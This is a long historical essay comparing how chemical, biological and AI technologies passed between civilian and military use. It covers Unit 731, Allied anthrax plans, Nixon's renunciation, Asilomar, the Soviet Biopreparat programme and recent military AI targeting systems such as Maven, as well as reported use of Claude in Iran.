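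Iraq also used gas on its own Kurdish population. ACOUP's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020) describes Iraq's attacks on Iran and at home as the largest burst of chemical weapons use since the First World War. The Geneva Protocol did not prevent them, and other governments did little in response. Iran could not retaliate with chemical weapons when the attacks began, and started its own chemical weapons programme because of them.

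## Biological weapons: used by Japan, held back by Britain and the United States

Iraq used nerve gas on an enemy that could not retaliate in kind, and Japan had done much the same to China with biological weapons forty years earlier. A *biological weapon* spreads a living organism, such as a bacterium, to cause disease. According to *Japanese Medical Atrocities in World War II* (Harris, 1999), Japan was the only country in that war to use both chemical and biological weapons in battle. Britain and the United States also worked on biological weapons but did not use them. Comparing the three countries should help explain why only Japan used them.

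### Unit 731

Ishii Shiro, a Japanese army doctor, spent two years visiting American and European laboratories and then persuaded the army to open a research laboratory for germ weapons in Tokyo in 1932. Tsuneishi (2005) reports in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* that people said the Geneva Protocol's ban on germ weapons had first convinced Ishii that Japan needed them.

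Ishii wanted to experiment on people, and he could do so in secret in Manchuria, which Japan had just occupied. In 1936 his organisation there became an official army unit, later known as Unit 731. It moved into a large complex at Pingfan, near Harbin, under the name of a water purification department. The army added sister units in Beijing, Nanjing, Guangzhou and Singapore, and by the end of 1939 the network had about 10,000 staff.

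The doctors deliberately infected prisoners, most of them Chinese, and killed those who survived. The prisoners included captured guerrillas, communists and ordinary criminals, and the staff called them all "logs". Many of the researchers were civilians. The first group of academics came from Kyoto Imperial University in 1938, and professors elsewhere encouraged their best students to join. Harris found in *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era* that few, if any, of their colleagues objected.

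### The attacks of 1939 to 1942

Tsuneishi regards most of Japan's germ attacks as field trials. In the first, in August 1939, Ishii's men contaminated a river that supplied water to Soviet troops during the fighting at Nomonhan, on the Mongolian border. They knew the method was unlikely to work, but apparently wanted to try it in combat. The attack probably harmed few Soviet soldiers, and at least one Japanese soldier died of typhoid he caught while helping to carry it out.

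From 1940, Japanese aircraft spread disease over Chinese towns. On 27 October that year they attacked the port of Ningbo with plague. The first victim died three days later, and the authorities sealed off the district. By the time the epidemic ended on 2 December, 106 people had died. Tsuneishi describes this as the deadliest of the attacks on towns but still considers it a military failure, because heavy bombers had flown dangerously low to achieve it. A month later an attack on Jinhua caused no outbreak. At Changde in 1941, the Chinese kept casualties below ten.

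In February 1941 Ishii admitted to his superior that deliberately spreading disease was harder than he had thought. The attacks continued anyway and grew much larger in 1942. During a campaign in Zhejiang province that year, Japanese troops advanced into areas their own side had contaminated. A Japanese medic whom the Americans later captured said that more than 10,000 of them fell ill and more than 1,700 died, mostly of cholera. He had seen the figures at a headquarters in Nanjing and believed the army had understated them. Some would have fallen ill anyway, as soldiers on campaign often did, but the losses were bad enough for the general staff to lose confidence in the weapon.

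### How many people died

Historians widely accept that about 3,000 people were killed at Pingfan. Tsuneishi used a list of specimens and an American report to count 850 deaths by July 1943, excluding later victims and those of the outdoor weapons tests. Harris estimates that the whole programme killed several hundred thousand people.

Estimates differ most on how many people died in the attacks outside the laboratories. Two researchers in Ningbo traced the dead there by name, which makes 106 a fairly secure figure, although some accounts give more than 1,500. If Ningbo was the worst of the attacks on towns, those attacks alone cannot account for hundreds of thousands of deaths. Most would have to come from the 1942 campaign and from epidemics that continued after the Japanese had left. Those deaths are the hardest to count because cholera and plague also broke out naturally in wartime China,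 millions of refugees were moving through the country, and few places kept records as good as Ningbo's.

The Japanese army also burned its papers and destroyed its laboratories when it surrendered. Researchers have since recovered some records, including the journal of a staff officer named Imoto. In *Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities*, Yang and Wang (2026) consider these a breakthrough in establishing when and where the attacks took place and how many people they harmed. The total number of people harmed is still uncertain and may well remain so.

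### Who authorised the attacks

The army in Manchuria proposed the new units to the Ministry of War in April 1936, and Emperor Hirohito approved them within months. This does not show that he approved the attacks, because the proposal described the units as "epidemic prevention" and by custom he signed almost everything his ministers and generals put before him. Harris thinks Hirohito's advisers probably knew about the experiments and told him, but calls the emperor's role somewhat unclear. Several of Hirohito's relatives certainly knew, since they visited the facilities.

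The Tokyo district court found in 2002 that the army's central command had ordered the attacks. Chinese victims had sued Japan in the Tokyo courts, which, as Yang and Wang report, confirmed the attacks but rejected the claims. The army in Manchuria was semi-independent and sometimes ignored orders from the capital, but Harris points out that the programme cost about $90 million a year in 1998 prices, which the high command could hardly have paid without asking what it was for.

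Military leaders in Tokyo authorized the attacks. No civilian minister had to agree, because the general staff answered to the emperor and not to the cabinet.

### Britain's cattle cakes and anthrax bombs

Britain began its programme because it feared a German germ attack. The minister in charge, Lord Hankey, urged Churchill to prepare so that Britain could retaliate, according to The War Zone's *The British Had A Plan To Drop Anthrax Laced Cattle Feed*. In 1942 and 1943, scientists from the military laboratory at Porton Down tested anthrax on sheep on Gruinard, a small island off north-west Scotland. The tests worked, and they left the island so contaminated that it stayed closed to the public until 1990.

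Porton also prepared five million pieces of poisoned cattle feed, which aircraft could have dropped to kill German livestock. These were a stopgap in case Britain needed to retaliate quickly. The main weapon was to be an anthrax bomb for use on cities, and in March 1944 Churchill approved an order for 500,000 from the United States.

The American programme had formally begun only the year before. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) describes its centre at Camp Detrick, Maryland, which employed about 4,000 people, and the Vigo plant near Terre Haute, Indiana. Vigo was meant to produce the anthrax and fill the bombs, but it had made none when the war ended.

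British planners had expected half a million bombs to be enough for a retaliatory attack on six German cities. In October 1944 the sub-committee in charge reported that the attack might need eight times as many, and that Britain could not wage biological war effectively before the spring of 1945. After four years' work in Britain, three in Canada and one in the United States, the Allies had two weapons, and mass production of one was still unproven. The chiefs of staff kept what they called a "token order" but did not increase it.

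### What Churchill wanted the weapon for

When he approved the order, Churchill wrote that if the enemy used germs, "the only deterrent would be our power to retaliate". Jones and Lewis (1987), in *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs*, quote this and several similar papers to argue against the historian Barton Bernstein's suggestion that British leaders might have considered using anthrax first. They are not neutral, since R. V. Jones had been a senior scientific intelligence officer in Churchill's wartime government and plainly admired him, but the documents support their argument. In April 1944 Churchill's military representative, General Hastings Ismay, wrote that neither Britain nor the United States would use germs except in retaliation, and then only after consulting the other.

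Churchill was much readier to use gas. In July 1944, while German flying bombs were hitting London, he asked his military advisers to consider a gas attack on Germany. He told them it was "absurd to consider morality on this topic" (quoted in International Churchill Society, 2022). The chiefs of staff advised against it and he gave way. Bernstein argued that in this mood Churchill might also have seriously considered anthrax (reported in the Los Angeles Times, *Nazi Germany Was Planned Target*). But his minutes that month mention only gas. Jones and Lewis add that he left out anthrax before his advisers had told him the anthrax bombs would not be ready, so the delay cannot explain the omission.

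Bernstein also asked how a secret weapon could deter anyone. Jones and Lewis reply that announcing a weapon Britain did not yet have would have invited an attack, or encouraged Germany to work harder on its own weapons. That was a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy also meant that the bombs deterred nobody during the war. Britain was preparing them for revenge, and possibly for deterrence later.

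### Why Japan used germs and the Allies did not

The Allies never had a usable anthrax bomb, which explains much of their restraint. They are therefore not a clear case of a state holding back a finished weapon, as Germany did with tabun. The cattle cakes are a better example. Britain had them for most of the war and could have dropped them, but it attached little importance to them, and killing cattle would not have changed the course of the war.

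Ishii's unit, however, attacked Ningbo before it had a reliable weapon, partly to find out whether its methods worked. Doubts about the weapon led Britain to run more tests on animals, while Japan tested it on Chinese towns. Ellul expected states to use a weapon once it was available, but Japan attacked even earlier. Doubts about military value restrained Japan only after the general staff had seen thousands of Japanese soldiers fall ill. Even then the work continued, and by the end of 1944 Ishii had a new bomb, which his unit was preparing to supply when the war ended.

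China's inability to retaliate in kind made the attacks less risky. Nomonhan fits this explanation less well, because the Soviet Union had run its own biological weapons programme since the 1920s. But that attack was small and secret, and it came when the fighting was nearly over, so Ishii may have expected the Soviet army not to notice. Allied restraint is harder to explain by fear of retaliation. By 1945 Japan had little means of striking the American mainland, and American planners were interested in attacking crops, which Chagares (2022), in a thesis on the wartime programme, describes as the preferred form of biological warfare. The United States burned Japanese cities that year but did not use disease against Japanese crops.

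There is some evidence of a moral objection. In his memoirs, Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, recalled a discussion in July 1944 about destroying Japan's rice crop with germs. He told the president that it would violate Christian ethics and the laws of war, but he also made the practical argument that the enemy would retaliate in kind. Roosevelt did not commit himself either way.

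The lack of civilian review in Japan probably mattered too. Britain had a procedure that let people outside the weapons programme refuse. Civilians were not always the more cautious ones, since the British prime minister wanted to consider gas and the military chiefs opposed it. In Japan, Ishii built the weapon, ran the experiments and helped to carry out the attacks, and he had to convince only other officers. Japanese military practice gave his victims no protection, and an army that allowed its doctors to kill prisoners in a laboratory was unlikely to object to the same doctors testing their results on a town.

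### The bargain for Japanese data

The United States had not used germs, but it wanted to learn from the Japanese who had. American investigators began questioning Ishii's officers in September 1945, and at first the Japanese hid the experiments on prisoners. At the end of 1946 the Soviet Union said it intended to prosecute, and a second round of American questioning revealed much more. According to Tsuneishi, the officers gave their research data in exchange for immunity. Reed's *The United States and the Japanese Mengele* describes two American intelligence memoranda from July 1947 which show that the officers also received money and other rewards.

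The final American report, in December 1947, described the results as valuable because "scruples attached to human experimentation" prevented American laboratories from obtaining them. American scientists kept to this moral rule in their own laboratories, but their government made a deal for results obtained by breaking it. The Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese prisoners at Khabarovsk in 1949, but none of the Unit 731 members who had returned to Japan faced trial. Many became leading figures in Japanese medicine. The American public learned of the deal only in 1981, when the journalist John Powell described it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

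### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

Tucker and Mahan (2009) recount in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* that by the late 1960s the United States had a large, extensively tested biological arsenal. It was also at war in Vietnam with an enemy that could not retaliate with biological weapons. It used tear gas and herbicides there, but not biological weapons. This is a better test of Ellul's claim than the Second World War, because the weapons were ready to use. China and North Korea had accused the United States of using biological weapons in the Korean War, but most Western historians reject the charge.

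On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and continue only defensive research. He warned that such weapons might cause global epidemics. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by Ed Regis, calls this a "red herring" because none of the diseases in the American arsenal spread from person to person. Regis suggests that the decision was influenced by a 1968 accident in Utah, when a nerve gas test killed about 3,000 sheep. The reviewer finds it more plausible that officials feared poor countries would copy the weapons as a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb.

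Nixon gave up biological weapons even though secret trials had shown that they could kill on a very large scale. There were doubts about whether the United States needed them, because they acted slowly and depended on the weather, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads had other ways to deter an attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying privately that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

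Military value explains Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons better than moral revulsion does. He kept the country's nerve gas, promising only not to use it first, and that promise did not cover tear gas or herbicides, which his forces were using at the time. If revulsion had been the main reason, nerve gas would have been hard to keep. Public disgust did make the decision popular and the weapons easier to give up, and opposition to the Vietnam War gave Nixon a reason to want that popularity.

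The announcement helped a British proposal for a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union had wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together, but it dropped that condition in 1971, and states began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Unlike the Geneva Protocol, the Convention banned developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons, but it provided for no inspections. American officials accepted this partly because they thought the weapons had so little military value that a country that cheated would gain no great advantage. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly expanded its programme.

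## Recombinant DNA: a voluntary pause and a secret weapons programme

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme in the early 1970s largely to exploit genetic engineering, which university biologists in California were then developing. Those biologists were worried enough about accidents to stop some of their own experiments. No army had asked for the technique, and their work had nothing to do with the Vietnam War, which the United States was still fighting. The technique's first product was human insulin, which American regulators approved as a medicine in October 1982.

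### What the biologists feared

To make recombinant DNA, biologists use enzymes that cut DNA at particular sequences and leave short overhanging ends. Two pieces with matching ends will join, even if one came from a toad and the other from a bacterium. Biologists can therefore insert a foreign gene into a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy, and put the plasmid into a living bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign gene. With the right control sequences, the bacterium also makes the protein that the gene encodes.

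The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into it. Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Berg's colleague Bob Pollack telephoned him that June to ask why. The virus made hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and some biologists thought it might cause cancer in people. Berg dismissed the worry at first, but dropped the experiment a few months later.

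By 1973 other laboratories could do similar work, and scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy's committee, which Berg chaired, published its answer as a letter in *Science* in July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

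- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The eleven signatories feared that an altered *E. coli* might escape, pass its new genes to other bacteria and spread through human or animal populations. They admitted that this was a judgement of "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since hardly anyone had done the relevant tests. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had led the work on the plasmid method, also signed, so some of those asking for the pause were among those with the most to lose from it.

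According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the moratorium. That is probably true of the laboratories whose work other scientists could follow, but nobody could check Soviet military institutes.

### Asilomar and the guidelines

The pause lasted until an international meeting at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, count 155 participants: 83 from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. They had mainly invited people who were doing or planning such experiments, along with experts on the possible hazards.

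A few lawyers also came. According to Michigan Public (2025), they warned that less well-informed outsiders would step in unless the scientists took the lead. The organisers drafted a statement at the end of the third day, and the participants debated it section by section and voted by a show of hands.

The Asilomar participants agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. The participants put even more trust in biological barriers, meaning bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed that scientists should defer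 a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines. Institutions had to follow them to receive NIH money, and according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025), even companies that received none complied voluntarily. NIH began to relax the rules at the end of 1978. Imperiale and Casadevall, both microbiologists, now think the early fears of monstrous microbes were greatly overstated. But the scientists of 1974 could not have known that, and the moratorium delayed some of their experiments by only seven months.

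The rules did not hold up commercial work for long. In 1978 scientists at Genentech, which Boyer had helped to found, and at the City of Hope medical centre made human insulin in *E. coli*. The drug company Eli Lilly brought it to market four years later. Until then, people with diabetes had injected insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. Human insulin was probably the first practical application of recombinant DNA, since the Asilomar statement had noted in 1975 that there were none yet.

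### Why Soviet scientists wanted a weapons programme

Soviet biology was weak in 1970. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and for years scientists could neither teach nor practise it openly. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) argues that leading biologists saw a military programme as the quickest way to catch up with the West.

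The most important of them was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a young chemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. He reportedly said that nobody in the leadership would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas concedes that Ovchinnikov may never have said this, but most of the former weapons scientists he and Milton Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov's influence was decisive. Several said he had no personal interest in weapons but wanted the money and power that came with them.

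His ally in the armed forces was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing germ weapons programme. Smirnov had to defend it against officers who thought it achieved little and that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Genetic engineering gave him a reason to expand the programme. Scientists could try to make plague resistant to common antibiotics, for example, or smallpox deadlier.

Both men could also point to the United States. Ovchinnikov probably argued that the Pentagon would soon use genetic engineering for weapons, and the secret police told the programme's scientists that the Americans were still working on offensive weapons. Nixon had ended that work in 1969, but American agencies used a double agent to feed the Soviets false reports that it was continuing in secret. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, calls this "incomprehensibly foolish"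 but concludes from his interviews that it did not affect the Soviet decision. Like Frisch and Peierls in 1940, the Soviet planners greatly overestimated the rival programme they were competing with, which in this case no longer existed. Ellul's point about competition still helps to explain why they started, since a country may compete with a programme it wrongly believes exists.

Leitenberg dates the decision to the end of 1971. Berg's group published the first recombinant molecules in 1972, so the Soviet leaders approved the expansion before anyone had shown that the technique worked. In 1974 the government followed its secret order with a public one promoting biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. American biologists had developed the technique with civilian research money, while Soviet biologists gained much of their support by promising weapons.

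### Biopreparat

Biopreparat, officially a maker of drugs and vaccines, was the programme's civilian front. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* says the government founded the organisation in 1973, though histories more often give April 1974, a few months before the Berg letter. The disguise worked because some of the business was real. The Soviet Union already had a large industry growing microbes for medicines and animal feed, and plants that grow different microbes look much alike.

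Besides Biopreparat, the programme included facilities run by the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in all, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Estimates of Biopreparat's staff range from 30,000 to 40,000. At least seven or eight of the plants were on standby for a major war and could together have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

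American intelligence had watched the Soviet programme for decades, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, but it did not know how large the programme was. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute, revealed much of its scale when he defected to Britain in 1989. Leitenberg dates the defection to late October, while Zilinskas gives March, which is probably a slip, since the two men wrote the standard history together. Britain and the United States formally protested in March 1990. They raised the matter up to fifteen times over the next year or so, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, kept denying that the programme existed.

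Ken Alibek, a more senior defector, followed in 1992. He had been Biopreparat's first deputy chief since 1988, and in his memoir, *Biohazard*, he described it as the hub of more than forty sites. Also in 1992, Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted that the programme had existed. Vladimir Putin's government later withdrew the admission and maintains that all the work was defensive.

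### What rests on documents and what on defectors

Evidence for the programme comes from more than defectors' accounts. Yeltsin admitted to it, and Western specialists visited Biopreparat's former plants under aid programmes that converted the plants to civilian use. In 2006, researchers also obtained Politburo papers from 1986 to 1992, which Leitenberg says prove that Gorbachev knew about the illegal work. Zilinskas's statement that all the documents of the time remain classified is therefore a little too strong, but it holds for the papers on the original decision.

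The evidence about motives is much thinner. Pasechnik described a memorandum in which Ovchinnikov urged the leadership to apply the new biology to weapons, but Pasechnik had never read it and was repeating what friends in the Academy of Sciences had told him. A recent director of Ovchinnikov's old institute, who had no reason to help the defectors, partly supported this account. He praised Ovchinnikov for persuading the leadership to take up the work and mentioned decrees of 1973, 1981 and 1985. Because the director called the work "biosecurity", his account confirms Ovchinnikov's role but not that Ovchinnikov was proposing weapons.

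The plans for using the weapons are the least certain part of the account. None of the people Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had a high enough clearance to see these plans, so the interviewees could offer only informed guesses based on conversations with military colleagues. The scientists' laboratory results are more certain because several of them described work they had done or supervised themselves, but outsiders have not been able to test most of the strains.

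### What Asilomar left out

When David Baltimore opened the Asilomar meeting for the organisers, he called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and said the meeting was not designed to deal with that. One working group, whose members included the microbiologist Richard Novick, thought military use was perhaps the greatest danger and proposed an international treaty against altering microbes for any military purpose. The organisers left the proposal out of their draft. At the final session Baltimore explained that the participants were split, since some saw a ban on any experiment as an attack on free inquiry. As a compromise, Berg suggested saying that there was a class of experiments nobody should do. The published version narrowed this to experiments that scientists should not do with the containment then available.

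South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) says the organisers feared an alarmist reaction and claimed that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered the matter. The fear is believable, but the Convention seems a less likely reason, at least for Baltimore, because shortly after the meeting he told an audience that a treaty would be a good idea. Cobb says an official from the American arms control agency then rang Baltimore to tell him that the 1972 Convention also applied to new biological weapons. The Emerald also says that a statement accompanying the final declaration mentioned biological warfare, but the Summary Statement does not.

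When the Soviet Union sent three respected scientists to Asilomar, its weapons programme was already under way. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up germ weapons, was not there, and Cobb found no sign that anyone had thought of inviting him. He would have known more about germ weapons than almost anyone in the room. A discussion of weapons would hardly have stopped the Soviet programme, which its government was ready to hide from presidents and prime ministers, but it might have made Western biologists more suspicious of the programme earlier.

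Assessments of Asilomar differed at its fiftieth anniversary in 2025. Imperiale and Casadevall call it a "remarkable success story" that led to insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops. Cobb concentrates on who was missing, including the radical group Science for the People, whose written submission most participants apparently threw away. Both are right about different aspects of the meeting. It dealt well with accidents, the danger most participants knew about, but barely addressed deliberate harm.

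The organisers of an anniversary summit, "The Spirit of Asilomar", tried to correct this. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that more than 300 people came, including social scientists, artists and 60 younger participants, and that biological weapons were part of one of the five main themes. But *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, written by attendees for the Los Angeles Review of Books, says there was too much going on for the kind of single, focused debate held at the 1975 meeting.

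### Why insulin came before a weapon

The first application of recombinant DNA was civil, by a wide margin. Human insulin made with the technique was on sale in the early 1980s. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 biological agents and the means to deliver them, but according to Leitenberg its stockpiles still held only bacteria and viruses that had not been genetically modified.

Civilian scientists deserve little credit for the fact that the military did not use recombinant DNA first. Their work was open and well funded, so it produced something useful quickly, but it also encouraged the Soviet programme. Ovchinnikov used Western progress as his main argument for the programme, and his colleagues could read the methods in scientific journals. The safety rules did not restrain the Soviet scientists. They wanted to give plague bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, one of the experiments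 that Berg's committee asked scientists to postpone.

A better explanation is that the weapon was harder to make. Making insulin requires putting one human gene in a harmless bacterium, which the manufacturer can discard after extracting the protein. An engineered germ has to stay alive and infectious through mass production, storage and spraying, and a new gene can easily weaken it. The Soviet biologists also started years behind.

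The Soviet Union had unmodified germs in stock and never used them in combat, so this difficulty does not explain why it refrained from biological warfare. The most likely reason is that the war the weapons were meant for never happened. The former scientists thought the targets were the survivors of a nuclear war with the United States, or the population of China. Zilinskas adds that the programme made no battlefield weapons, so it had little to offer the Soviet army in Afghanistan in the 1980s, against an enemy that could not have retaliated in kind. Although Imperiale and Casadevall credit the Convention with keeping the world safe from biological warfare, it can hardly have restrained the Soviet government, which violated it for as long as it was in force.

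Nixon's 1969 decision to end the offensive biological weapons programme probably did more than Asilomar to keep recombinant DNA out of American weapons. Leitenberg notes that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something the Americans had already begun, including a search for antibiotic-resistant strains by older methods. If the American programme had survived, it could have drawn on the best molecular biologists in the world, and an engineered weapon might have been ready not long after recombinant insulin. Outsiders don't know whether Russia has built one since 1990, because its three main military laboratories were still closed to them when Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote.

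## Artificial intelligence in military use, 2017 to 2026

Recombinant DNA produced a medicine long before any army had a weapon made with it. Modern AI also reached civilian users first, but armies adopted it within a few years, mostly by buying products that companies already sold to the public. In March 2026 the United States was using a system that included Claude, an AI model available to anyone through a website, to choose bombing targets in Iran.

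### Civil first, apart from the early research

The American armed forces paid for much of the early research on AI. The navy supported the perceptron, a simple learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented in 1958. From the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, funded laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and at first rarely asked them to work on particular weapons. Even so, one of the first commercially useful AI programs, XCON, was civilian. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used it from 1980 to check customers' orders. In 1991 the US military used a program called DART to plan transport for the Gulf War.

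Today's systems rely on *machine learning*, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a person wrote. Machine learning began to work well on photographs in 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017 Google researchers published the design behind today's *large language models*, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can answer questions or write software. OpenAI released one to the public as ChatGPT in November 2022.

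Companies paid for most of this later work. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) repeat a point Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison made in 2023, that governments led the development of nuclear weapons while private companies are driving AI. According to George Washington University, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has said that companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars and "we're just catching up to that". This passage of civil technology into military use is called *spin-on*. It is the reverse of the spin-off that produced the Shippingport power station.

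Large language models were first used for civilian purposes, but the first use of targeting software was bound to be military because the Pentagon ordered it for that purpose.

### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Its software used image recognition to sort footage from the Middle East and pick out possible militant hideouts (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Analysts then decided what the images showed and whether to act on them. People had already been using similar software for years to search their own photographs.

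Google worked on Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees objected. The data analysis company Palantir took over, so the protest did not stop the project. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how Maven grew from a video tool into a *decision-support system*, software that analyses data and proposes targets or plans for people to approve or reject. It now proposes targets, matches them with available weapons and assesses damage after a strike. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a permanent programme with its own long-term funding.

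Maven's existence and purpose are well established, since officials have discussed both openly. The accuracy of the early versions is less clear, because the Pentagon published little about their performance.

### Gaza and Ukraine

Israel used decision-support systems in Gaza after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. The most detailed account appeared in April 2024 in *+972*, a magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, which had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. It described the Gospel, a system that proposed buildings to bomb, and Lavender, which rated how likely individual residents were to belong to an armed group. At one point Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. Officers had to approve each name, but some said they spent only about 20 seconds on it, although the army knew that roughly one name in ten was wrong.

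The officers were anonymous but described their own work. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was just a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to verify every target independently. Both sides agree that the tool existed but disagree about how carefully people checked its output.

The number of strikes does not settle that dispute. Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths, notes that Israel announced 11,000 targets struck in Gaza in the first 23 days of the war, about 478 a day. Software that proposes targets would make that pace easier to sustain, but an army that has spent years preparing a target list can also strike quickly. In September 2024 Israel said it had hit 1,600 Hezbollah targets in Lebanon in 24 hours. The number then dropped to 280, which looks more like a prepared list running out.

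In Ukraine, drone makers have put machine learning into the weapon itself. Both armies jam the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot, and the link often fails in the last few hundred metres, when the drone flies low. Some drones now carry a small computer with image-recognition software. The pilot marks a target on the video screen, and the software tracks it and steers the drone into it even if the link fails. A person still chooses what to attack, but may be unable to call off the attack once the link is lost. Soldiers and manufacturers have shown this guidance working, so there is little doubt that it exists. Claims about how often it hits are less reliable, because they come mostly from the people who make or fly the drones.

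Some drones may already attack without a pilot choosing the target. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a New York Times report of 24 August 2026 on the use of fully autonomous drones. Their software ran on chips from Nvidia, which first became known for video game graphics.

### The operation against Maduro

American special forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Anthropic's Claude in the operation. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). The military had access to Claude through Palantir.

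Anthropic declined to comment on whether the military had used Claude in the raid and said only that every user had to follow its policies, according to Christou's *US Military Used Anthropic’s AI Model Claude in Venezuela Raid, Report Says* (2026). Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* (2026) adds that an Anthropic employee allegedly asked someone at Palantir afterwards how Claude had been used, which would mean that at least some of the company's staff did not know.

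None of this establishes what Claude did. It may have helped plan the raid, as some reports suggested, or only summarised documents. The case is reasonable evidence that the planners had access to the model, but it only weakly supports the claim that the model affected the raid.

### The war with Iran

The evidence is much better for Iran, which the United States and Israel began bombing on 28 February 2026. On 12 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's role on the record, though at a conference organised by Palantir. According to Klare, Maven combined radar signals, communications, and satellite and drone images into a single picture. It also identified the unit best able to strike a target, and proposed the weapon and the direction of attack. A commander could then choose by clicking on a screen.

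Claude's role is less certain. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) cites anonymous sources who said that Claude partly powered the American version of Maven, and that the combination had turned weeks of planning into real-time operations. Klare says commanders could use the combined system to list targets of one kind, such as missile batteries, and rank them by importance. Defense One disagrees about Claude's contribution. It notes that Maven's main functions are older than any large language model, and regards Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps the other programs work together.

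These accounts may differ less than they seem to. If an officer asks in plain English for every missile battery near the coast, and Claude passes the request to the programs that hold the data, Claude has helped to select targets without recognising any of them. The commander of the campaign, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed only that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools".

Cooper also said that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. Normally, a commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike. A specialist then chooses suitable weapons, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders. A three-star commander usually approves the targets. Maven speeds up several of these steps. People who have less time for each decision may simply accept what the software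 proposes, a habit called *automation bias*.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 175 people, according to Iranian state media. The building had once been part of a naval base, but a wall had separated it from the base for about ten years. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the United States was responsible and had probably used outdated targeting data.

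Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post much the same, adding that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Defense One argues that Maven let planners move faster than they could check the old data. This is plausible, because three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have received a fresh review. But nobody has shown that slower planners would have caught the mistake, and armies hit the wrong buildings because of old maps long before they had AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in this strike.

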